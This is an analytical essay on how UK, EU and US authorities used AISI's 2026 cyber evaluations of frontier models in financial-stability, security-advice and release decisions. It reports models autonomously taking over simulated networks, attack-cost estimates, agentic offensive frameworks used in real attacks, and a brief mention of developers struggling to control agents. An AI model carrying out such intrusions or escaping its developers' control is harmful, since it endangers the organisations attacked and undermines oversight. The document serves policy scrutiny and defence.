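Since the spring of 2026, UK financial regulators have used AISI's results to judge how much danger AI poses to banks, insurers and payment systems, although AISI's cyber ranges simulate a small company, an industrial plant and a research business, not a bank. The Bank of England supervises banks and insurers through its Prudential Regulation Authority, and its Financial Policy Committee looks for threats to the whole financial system. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates firms' conduct, and the Treasury is the government department responsible for the sector's resilience. In April the Bank co-signed a statement that the sector was prepared for the new models, and by November it was planning a stress test that included them. AISI's figures support the first step in the argument from a capable model to a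 financial crisis, but provide little evidence for the later steps.

### April: a sector called "prepared"

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Five days later, Reuters (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury were holding urgent talks about the model with major banks and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). AISI published its evaluation on 13 April. Unless AISI had shared its results privately, Anthropic's announcement prompted the regulators' response, and AISI's measurements supported it later.

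The Bank put Mythos on the agenda of the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG) (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic’s Mythos With Banks*, 2026). The group includes the chief executives of the UK's eight largest banks, along with insurers, infrastructure providers and officials (The Next Web, *UK banks get their Mythos briefing within days*). After it met on 22 April, its co-chairs said that the industry "is prepared for these developments and emerging cyber risks more broadly" (James, Reuters, 2026).

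Bloomberg Law's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026) attributes the judgement that banks are prepared to an industry group, but the Bank of England co-chairs that group with the trade body UK Finance. The passages James quotes contain no AISI figure and no evidence about the firms. By then, AISI had reported that Mythos Preview took over a small undefended network in three of ten attempts. That result neither supports nor contradicts the group's statement, because AISI tested the attacker's tool and not the banks' defences.

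### May: better than a skilled practitioner?

The tone had changed three weeks later, on 15 May, when the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury warned in a joint statement that current frontier models "are already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve", at significantly higher speed, greater scale and lower cost. The version on the FCA website gives no figure or source for this claim. By then, AISI had published enough for readers to check most of it.

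The claim about skill is fairly well supported on single tasks. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 passed around 70% of their attempts at expert tasks, which are one tier above practitioner on AISI's scale. If AISI graded the tasks correctly, a practitioner should fail many of them, but this comparison isn't based on practitioners attempting the same tasks.

The claim is weaker for complete attacks. The best version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in only six of ten attempts. AISI estimated that the attack would take an expert 20 hours, assuming that the expert finishes it. A skilled person might therefore be slower than the models but more reliable.

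The most striking evidence on speed came from one reverse-engineering challenge in AISI's April evaluation of GPT-5.5. The model solved it in 10 minutes 22 seconds, roughly 70 times as fast as a human expert, who needed about 12 hours. One task can't establish a general ratio, and this one may overstate models' speed advantage because much of reverse engineering is reading code, which models do very quickly.

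AISI had also estimated that a long run on The Last Ones with Opus 4.6 cost about $85, far less than 20 hours of an expert's time. But Opus 4.6 never completed the attack, so the estimate covers only an incomplete attempt. The claim about scale is an inference from the fact that anyone with enough money can run many copies of a model at once.

The sentence is defensible for the two best models on self-contained tasks, but it covers current frontier models in general and their cyber capabilities as a whole. The statement also doesn't mention that AISI's ranges had no defenders.

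### July: the Financial Stability Report and the Governor's letter

The July edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) is much more careful. It cites more of AISI's work than the May statement did:

- the chart of time horizons at 80% reliability, under a heading that says the latest models "exceed previous projections";
- GPT-5.5's time on the reverse-engineering challenge;
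- the completion of both cyber ranges;
- the finding that open-weight models may trail closed ones by only four to eight months.

It concludes that frontier AI has significantly increased the risks to financial stability from cyber and operational weaknesses. It also states that AISI's tests had no active defenders and so don't show that models can reliably attack well-defended targets undetected.

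The time horizons are least certain for the models that worried the Bank most, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, because both had solved nearly all the tasks in AISI's suite. The report also gives METR's 16-hour estimate for software tasks, which is at the limit of what METR can measure reliably. Both problems make it hard to say how much the models had improved, but neither undermines the conclusion that they had improved quickly.

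The report also describes both ranges as company networks, although Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system. This error obscures a result the Bank could have used, because the report warns that an attack on energy or telecoms could spread to finance.

Much of the Bank's argument doesn't depend on AISI. By 22 May, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to find 23,019 candidate flaws in open-source software and had disclosed 1,596 of them to the people who maintain the code. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, about 20 times its normal rate. Firms have to check, prioritise, fix and test each relevant flaw before they change a live system, and a rushed change can cause an outage. If a bank makes 100 security changes a month and one in 500 goes wrong, it can expect an incident about every five months. With 500 changes a month, it can expect one every month, even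 if the failure rate stays the same.

The Bank expects that whether attackers or defenders gain more will depend on how much further the models improve, how soon malicious actors get them and how quickly firms adapt. The Financial Policy Committee describes three indicative scenarios but does not give probabilities for them in its discussion. In the best case, defenders keep up and the main problem is the strain of constant patching. In an intermediate case, large firms cope but a failure at a shared supplier hits several of them at once. In the worst case, unfixed flaws pile up and attacks disrupt payments, trading and settlement across the sector.

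Andrew Bailey, the Governor, set out the same reasoning on 9 July in a letter to Dame Meg Hillier, chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee. Bailey (2026) cites AISI's evaluation of GPT-5.5 in a footnote but quotes no score from it. He writes that malicious actors "could, in theory" use such models to help them attack institutions, which is much more cautious than the May statement.

According to the letter, the Bank can't publish some of its supervisory information about how well individual firms have prepared, so outsiders can't fully check its judgement. The letter also shows that the plan to test the sector against AI predates Anthropic's Mythos announcement. Bailey had told the committee on 1 April, six days before the announcement, that the Bank was working AI scenarios into its cyber tests.

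### BIS Bulletin 129 and the price of an attack

The same month, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, published a more quantitative account, *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026). It cites AISI's pass rates on expert-level tasks, 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 71.4% for GPT-5.5, and the takeovers of The Last Ones. It says GPT-5.5 "performed even better", but the gap of 2.8 points is too small to rank the two models. Even if all 95 tasks in AISI's suite were expert-level, each score would have a standard error of about four points, assuming success rates varied between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.4.

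Aldasoro and colleagues attribute the models' strength at cyber attack to the logs, error messages or code produced at each stage, which a model can read to check at once whether a step has worked. Defenders can use the same feedback, but they have to protect every system all the time, while an attacker needs only one way in. The researchers therefore conclude that cheaper tools may favour attackers even if both sides adopt them equally fast.

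They also estimate that a full attack uses about 100 million tokens, which would cost $5,000–$10,000 with Mythos Preview, about a fifth of that with GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8, and as little as $50–$100 with a cheap model such as DeepSeek's. Some corrections would raise these estimates and others would lower them.

The cost estimates for the leading models look too high. A successful attack can use fewer than 100 million tokens, and most of those are text the model rereads, for which developers charge much less. AISI puts the cost of 100 million tokens with Opus 4.6 at $85, between a twelfth and a twenty-fourth of what Aldasoro and colleagues calculate for the later Opus 4.8. If Mythos Preview costs five times as much as Opus, as their ratio implies, a run would cost about $425. With three successes in ten runs, each completed attack would cost about $1,400, compared with at least $16,700 on the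 BIS figures.

Whether the May statement was right about cost depends on whose prices are used. An expert who charged $150 an hour would cost $3,000 for 20 hours. The model costs less than that on AISI's prices and several times as much on the BIS ones. AISI's prices are probably closer to the real cost, since they come from actual runs.

The figure for cheap models has the opposite fault. DeepSeek V4 Pro did poorly on The Last Ones, so an attempt costing $50–$100 is currently very likely to fail.

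The bulletin also gives counts of critical software vulnerabilities. Organisations reported about 10 a day from 2022 to 2025, and almost 20 a day between 1 April and 18 May 2026. Aldasoro and colleagues warn that such counts also reflect the growth of the software industry and of security research. They recommend that authorities coordinate the search for flaws. Firms will probably search too little on their own, because a firm that finds a flaw in shared software pays for the search while other users get most of the benefit.

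### August and November: the G20 letter and the 2027 stress test

Bailey also chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities in 24 countries and jurisdictions. According to CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026), Anthropic agreed to brief FSB members on Mythos at Bailey's request, which gave them an independent source of information on the model. In late August he wrote to the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies. The FSB's summary of the letter (2026) gives no AISI figure. It warns that frontier AI may alter "the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk" and so undermine confidence across the system.

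The July report and the letter to Hillier use nearly the same words. The three documents share an author or chairman, so the FSB's warning adds authority to the Bank's judgement but little independent evidence. Agreement between the Bank and the BIS is also weaker evidence than it seems, because both rely on the same AISI tests. *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), from the ESRB, the European Union's board for systemic risk, also reprints an AISI figure in an appendix.

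The G20 letter differs from the Bank's earlier documents mainly in its requests to governments. According to The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, the letter warns that many countries have no safeguards for the development and release of advanced models. Bailey called for coordinated action to fill this gap.

The Bank of England published its next *Financial Stability Report* (2026) on 26 November. Its summary points to progress in AI agents and open-weight models and to recent incidents in which developers struggled to control agents, and it describes cyber and operational risks as a more prominent threat than before. The summary cites no AISI score. AISI published its Zero Energy results five days after the report, too late for it to cite them.

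The same report announced that the Bank will include a frontier AI scenario in its 2027 Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST), according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The test will examine how institutions and the wider sector respond to disruption and restore services, and how the disruption could affect financial stability. The Bank is also updating CBEST, its programme of security tests based on intelligence about real attackers, and had scheduled a December exercise on how authorities would coordinate during several incidents at once. In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 88% of responding firms expected frontier AI's cyber capabilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years.

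CORST is separate from the system-wide exploratory scenario, which the Bank uses to study how shocks spread through financial markets. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported in October that AI was one option for the next scenario, but the Bank hadn't decided.

### From a capable model to a financial crisis

AI-enabled attacks can threaten the financial system only if several conditions hold at once, and there is less evidence for each condition than for the one before it.

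| Link | Best public evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A model can attack a network by itself | AISI's tasks and ranges | Measured, without active defenders |
| Malicious actors get such a model | Open-weight lag, jailbreak tests | Lag measured, attackers' actual access judged |
| Firms have weaknesses it can exploit | Flaws found in widely used software | Flaws counted, banks' exposure judged |
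| Many firms depend on the same weak supplier | Known reliance on a few providers | Dependence known, effect of an attack judged |
| Important services stop | Scenarios and exercises | Assumed |
| The disruption threatens financial stability | Scenarios | Assumed |

AISI's work provides direct evidence of the model's capability and partial evidence of attackers' access to it. The lag of open-weight models shows when anyone could download a model with a given capability, but not when a criminal group will use it. The public evidence on firms' weaknesses is about software in general. Supervisors know more about particular banks, but they share what they know with the public only as an overall judgement.

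Banks do depend on shared suppliers, but no measurement shows how likely an attack on a supplier is to succeed or how many banks would lose service. For the last two links, the regulators assume a severe case and consider what would follow. In one such case from the government's National Risk Register, as The Record describes it, an attack overwrites data at the core of the financial system, restoring the data takes years, and people who no longer trust their balances withdraw their money.

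Test scores alone leave the risk to the sector very uncertain, as a rough calculation with invented percentages illustrates. Suppose a model can certainly carry out the attack, and each of the other five links in the chain has a 20% to 80% chance of occurring, given the ones before it. The chance of the whole chain is then between 0.03% and 33%. Measuring the model more precisely would not narrow that range.

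CORST should therefore give regulators more information about the sector's risk than another AISI score would. In a stress test, they can assume that an attack has succeeded and examine what happens to services afterwards. Bailey says in his letter that the Bank's whole approach to resilience already assumes disruption will happen. The test still won't show how likely the attack is.

If models find more flaws and firms rush to patch them, services can fail even without an attacker. This part of the Bank's case depends only on the rise in reported flaws, which organisations have counted, and the judgement that firms will struggle to keep up. It requires no assumption about what a model could do against a well-defended bank.

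### Acting before the attacks

By the end of August, according to The Record, security agencies and companies had seen more patches but no widespread exploitation of the newly disclosed flaws. The regulators had been urging firms to act since the spring, mainly because time was short. On AISI's estimate of the lag, anyone might be able to download a model comparable to Mythos Preview by December 2026, eight months after its announcement and before the 2027 stress test began. The release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November bore out that estimate. A bank that waited for proof of attacks would have to replace old systems and rehearse its recovery while the attacks were under way.

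The Bank also argues that the remaining limits on models may not last. Models quickly became much better at sustained reasoning, recovering from errors and using tools, and reliable attacks on defended targets require these same abilities. Aldasoro and colleagues also point out that waiting for observed attacks would produce late and incomplete evidence, because attackers don't report which tools they used.

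One objection is that results from AISI's undefended ranges are weak evidence of how a model would perform against a large bank, which has staff who watch for intruders and can cut off a machine within minutes. Irregular's finding that the much newer GPT-6 Astra still failed against fully hardened targets gives this objection some support. Acting quickly also has drawbacks. The Bank concedes that rushed patches can cause outages and that the effort could divert money from innovation and other investment.

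I would not, on this evidence, expect a model to take over a major bank unaided.

The regulators' intermediate scenario, however, requires only a successful attack on a smaller supplier that many banks share. Such a supplier's network may resemble AISI's test networks more closely than a large bank's does. The public evidence doesn't include a test of suppliers' defences, so how much more closely is unknown.

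The objection would matter most if regulators had used the scores to justify expensive new rules. Instead, they mostly asked for faster patching, tighter access control and rehearsed recovery, which also protect a bank against human attackers. This is a reasonable response, since the evidence about the models is strong but the evidence about the banks is weak.

### What firms had to do

The joint statement created no new duties. It says that firms "need to take action" on frontier AI under the operational resilience rules that already bind them, and a note at the end says that it isn't intended to introduce new expectations. Within those rules it lists steps that firms should take:

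- make sure that boards understand the risks, and direct investment to systems that their makers no longer support;
- find, rank and fix flaws faster and in larger numbers, with automation where appropriate;
- keep track of outside software and services, including open-source code;
- limit who and what can reach important systems, and consider AI-enabled defences;
- be able to respond to disruption and recover quickly.

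CMORG's guidance in June was more specific but advisory. Firms may have to cut the time they take to fix flaws from weeks to days, and sometimes to hours, according to A&O Shearman's *CMORG guidance on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026). The recommended controls include making a named executive responsible, agreeing emergency patching routes in advance, isolating or removing outdated technology, and planning with other firms for large-scale patching, according to Financial Institutions News' *Operational resilience group publishes frontier AI guidance* (2026).

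In July the Bank of England set up a forum where firms with access to advanced models share what they learn with regulators, the Treasury and the NCSC. One of the forum's articles, the Bank's *Frontier AI*, explains how to design the software around a model so that firms can use the model safely for cyber defence.

The Bank is considering stricter requirements for firms that run critical services. These firms might have to be able to do a "bare metal rebuild", which means restoring systems from scratch in an isolated environment, or have a stand-in facility that keeps a minimum service going. Bailey also wants the government to bring into effect its regime for critical third parties, which would let regulators oversee the most important suppliers directly.

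UK Finance described a consultation on managing cyber risk as the July report's main forward-looking commitment. The consultation opened in November and runs until 26 February 2027. According to Business Quarter, the draft guidance explains how existing requirements apply to cyber security and adds no rules. In the euro area, by contrast, the European Central Bank wrote to the chief executives of significant banks setting out its supervisory expectations on AI-related cyber threats, according to MFSA's *Frontier AI Models Could Strain Cyber Resilience in the Financial System*. The British joint statement does not tie a firm's duties to a test score, so a much better result on AISI's next range would not by itself change what a bank has to do.

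## Security advice and release decisions: how results are used outside finance

On 1 December 2026, the day AISI published its Zero Energy results, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told UK organisations to reassess their cyber risk. Six months earlier, the US government had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. Holding back a model on the basis of test results requires stronger evidence than giving security advice does. Good security advice is worth following even if the danger is smaller than the tests suggest, but holding back a model has drawbacks that only a real danger would justify.

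### From one test network to British companies

The NCSC gave this advice in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), a blog post by Peter Haigh. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the agency considers it "possible – perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British company networks. It thinks this applies especially to networks that don't meet Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic protections, or the Cyber Assessment Framework, which the NCSC wrote mainly for operators of essential services.

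Applying the Zero Energy result to these networks requires only a fairly small inference. AISI followed many recommended practices when it built the range and planted no way in, yet GPT-6.2 Astra took it over in all 12 runs. A network that lacks even the basic protections should usually be easier to attack. But AISI doesn't estimate how many networks are vulnerable, and the test results can't be used to work that out. An estimate would require surveying real networks and finding out how quickly their owners respond to alerts.

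The NCSC also warns that the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today. Zero Energy had no security team. The agency expects that such attacks would probably be detectable, but detection helps only if someone acts on it in time.

"Possible – perhaps likely" is less precise than the language of the NCSC's formal assessments. British intelligence analysts share a scale on which "likely" means roughly 55–75% and "highly likely" 80–90%. The NCSC team that works to those standards produced *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), which looks ahead to 2028 and draws on classified intelligence as well as industry, academic and public sources. Outsiders can't check the classified intelligence, but it gives the agency evidence beyond AISI's ranges.

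### Patching within hours

The NCSC gives technical teams three priorities. First, they should secure internet-facing systems by taking offline anything that doesn't need to be there and moving much of the rest behind a login system or a private company connection. Second, they should replace or remove old systems that nobody can scan, patch or monitor, and until then treat them as possibly compromised. Third, they should strengthen the rest of the network with passkeys, tested backups and incident response practice. The agency also believes any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date.

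Zero Energy gives the least support to the first of these priorities, protecting internet-facing systems, because the misconfigured router let the models bypass the company's internet-facing machines. The case for this priority comes mainly from real attacks and long experience.

For the systems that stay online, the NCSC wants patches installed "within hours (rather than days)". To use invented numbers, if attackers have a 1% chance each hour of finding and exploiting a newly announced flaw on a particular server, an owner who patches after six hours faces a risk of about 6%, compared with just over 50% after three days. If AI doubled the hourly chance, the owner would have to patch about twice as fast to keep the risk the same. Zero Energy can't show how much difference a few hours make, because its machines were missing about two months of updates.

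Patching this fast is also risky. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) cites a warning from Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, that a bad patch can take down the connection staff use to reach their systems. That is a good reason to reduce the number of exposed systems first, because a team with ten servers on the internet can test each patch more carefully than a team with two hundred.

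Chismon also thinks automated tools suit attack better than defence, because defence often has no clear success state and mistakes happen on live systems. AISI's cyber ranges measure attack, so a perfect score on one doesn't show that the same model would defend a network equally well. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a government case study, describes separate trials of frontier models in departments' own cyber defence and cites AISI's evaluations as evidence of the models' growing ability.

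The NCSC acknowledges that none of the advice is new. It would also protect an organisation against human attackers, so it is a sound use of an uncertain result. A company would be right to take forgotten servers offline even if the models turned out to be half as good against real networks as against Zero Energy.

### Open-weight models in 2027

The agency forecasts that open-weight models will probably reach comparable cyber ability during 2027, based on AISI's estimates that they trail the frontier by four to six months. OpenAI published its documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, so a lag of that length would mean an open-weight equivalent between mid-March and mid-May 2027. The forecast would still hold if the lag were twice as long. That margin is sensible because earlier open-weight models were further behind on long attacks than on short tasks.

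Such a model would also change how far AISI's result applies, because AISI tested the Astra models with their cyber safeguards switched off, and criminals could switch off the safeguards on a model they had downloaded.

In an earlier assessment of the threat to 2027, the NCSC judged it highly likely that AI tools would give intrusion capability to a wider range of state and non-state attackers. The attacks of autumn 2026 fit that forecast, but it was so broad that many other outcomes would have fit too. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026), published in November, gives a warning that is easier to check, that the UK faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. It blames years of "tech on the cheap".

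### The attacks that organisations have reported

A model first completed one of AISI's cyber ranges in April 2026. There was no matching rise in attacks for months afterwards, and Martin still reported none in late September. On 24 November, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) reported "a marked rise" since September.

*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks". These are scaffolds that security teams built to test their own organisations' defences. Attackers combine them with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to closed ones. The most prominent, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

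Compared with people working without such tools, the frameworks are faster, search more thoroughly, learn immediately from failures and cost little to run at scale. This supports one of the main implications of AISI's tests, that a model can keep trying cheaply until something works. It also shows, as no simulation can, that models are useful to attackers on real networks.

The new element of Zero Energy was the Astra models' original research, which the reports don't confirm. The NCSC says none of the weaknesses attackers exploited that autumn were novel, and the tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker couldn't already get. Best practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. A forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes, but finding it doesn't require a model that can defeat a hardened network.

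The absence of more advanced attacks does not show that AISI's result is wrong. The attackers mostly seem to have had weaker models than the ones AISI tested, or models with safeguards. They also had little reason to try anything difficult while easier targets were available.

The NCSC found that defenders can easily detect the frameworks. This supports the objection that ranges without defenders overstate what a model could do against an alert security team. This evidence isn't decisive, because organisations can report only the attacks they notice, so any quiet attacks would be missing from it. The agency also warns that future frameworks may put more effort into stealth.

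On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told Parliament's Liaison Committee that more AI-assisted attacks had been reported to the NCSC in November than in the previous six months combined, according to the transcript published by Byrne (2026) in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Burnham gave no underlying numbers, so the totals might be 12 and 10 or 1,200 and 1,000. Organisations may also have become more likely to report attacks, or to describe them as AI-assisted, as the subject got more attention.

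It is hard to establish that a particular attack used AI. Burnham told the committee there was evidence that AI had assisted an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions the week before, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) says that investigations were still under way but that the attack's speed and nature suggested AI tools. An investigator can reasonably infer this, but if officials class attacks as AI-enabled because they are fast, the resulting list can't be used as evidence that AI makes attacks faster.

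Counts of serious attacks may improve if the government passes its planned Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require providers of essential services, data centres and managed IT companies to report such attacks within 24 hours. Consistent reporting would make it easier to compare one month with another, but it would still be hard to tell whether an attacker used AI.

### What happened in Washington

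An earlier draft of the June 2026 executive order would have given the US government 90 days with a new model before release, according to Lawfare. The final version asks developers for up to 30 days and places the reviews in the security establishment rather than the civilian standards office that had run the government's evaluations until then.

The shorter window limits what evaluators can find out. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy in four days, so a month is enough for that kind of test, but the 2025 trial of novices in a biology laboratory took eight weeks. A 30-day review of biological risk therefore has to rely mostly on automated tests.

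On 12 June, soon after President Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes a federal ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models, perhaps because a company can't easily check every user's nationality. They became available again on 1 July.

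OpenAI then confirmed on 26 June that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 series only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the government, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). OpenAI said it did not think this kind of process should become the long-term default, but called it the best way to work with the administration towards wider access. RANE argues that such restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors.

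Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement, but concludes that the government now has one in practice. The progressive Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) also calls the framework voluntary "in name only", and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had described it as involuntary preapproval by late June. These descriptions seem fair, because a developer that has seen a competitor lose access to its customers will find it hard to refuse a request.

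### The missing test results

Little is publicly known about the role of tests in these decisions. The Foundation for American Innovation attributes the withdrawal of Fable to security fears, which could have come from a test score, a flaw in the model's safeguards or intelligence about who was using it. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but didn't publish it. It was still refusing to release information about it in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't check whether there is a threshold, or whether the government applies the same one to every company.

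Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports criticism that the system is arbitrary and acts only after release, and suspicion that officials were punishing Anthropic, which had been feuding with the administration over military uses of its models. The limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks later weaken that suspicion somewhat, because they show that Anthropic was not the only target, but they don't show that either decision was based on a test.

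Later events don't reveal a simple rule about capability either. GPT-5.6 Sol, from the series that OpenAI had to limit in June, later failed every attempt at Zero Energy, while GPT-6.2 Astra, which succeeded every time, was released in November. The government may have judged that Astra's stronger safeguards made up for its greater ability, or that the frontier had moved so far that holding Astra back would achieve little. Either could be a good reason. A capability score from a model without safeguards isn't enough to decide whether to release the protected version. A sound decision also needs test results for the safeguards and a comparison with models already available.

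Some secrecy may be justified, because a detailed report on what a model can attack might help attackers, and some of the testing draws on classified information. But *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* includes the complaint that classifying how the system works hides it even from most laboratory staff, who lack security clearance. AISI has shown that a government can publish success rates, costs and test conditions without publishing a usable attack. The US government could also publish its thresholds and the reasons for each decision. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes the current approach, which lacks this disclosure, as a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions, and Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) describes it as an example of the administration's usual reliance on broad executive discretion.

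### Who can demand a test, and who can stop a release

AISI has neither power. It finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra four days before OpenAI documented the model. AISI published the results two weeks after that, too late for the public to use them to influence the release. In November Burnham called for independent experts to check developers' work, possibly from inside the laboratories. For now his office has asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluation. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was struggling to agree how far its rules should go.

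The European Union has the strongest powers on paper. Under Article 92 of its AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model to judge compliance when the developer's information isn't enough, or to investigate a risk to the Union as a whole. The Commission can demand access to the model through a programming interface or to its source code, and can appoint outside experts to test it. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's timetable set 2 August 2026 as the start of these enforcement powers. The Act doesn't require developers to pass a government test before releasing a model.

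Three proposals in the US Congress would give testing and release decisions a clearer legal basis, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None had become law by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

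| Authority | Power to demand access for testing | Power to stop or withdraw a model |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | None | None |
| CAISI | None, relies on agreements | None |
| US Commerce Department | None under the June order | Used export controls to force a withdrawal |
| EU AI Office and Commission | Yes, in set circumstances | Yes, with fines |
| Proposed US regulator | Evaluations in all three proposals | Yes, in all three proposals |

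These powers work best on closed models, because no government can recall the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would also start only 18 months after the act passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would start in mid-2028, after the date by which the NCSC expects open-weight models to match the ones that solved Zero Energy.
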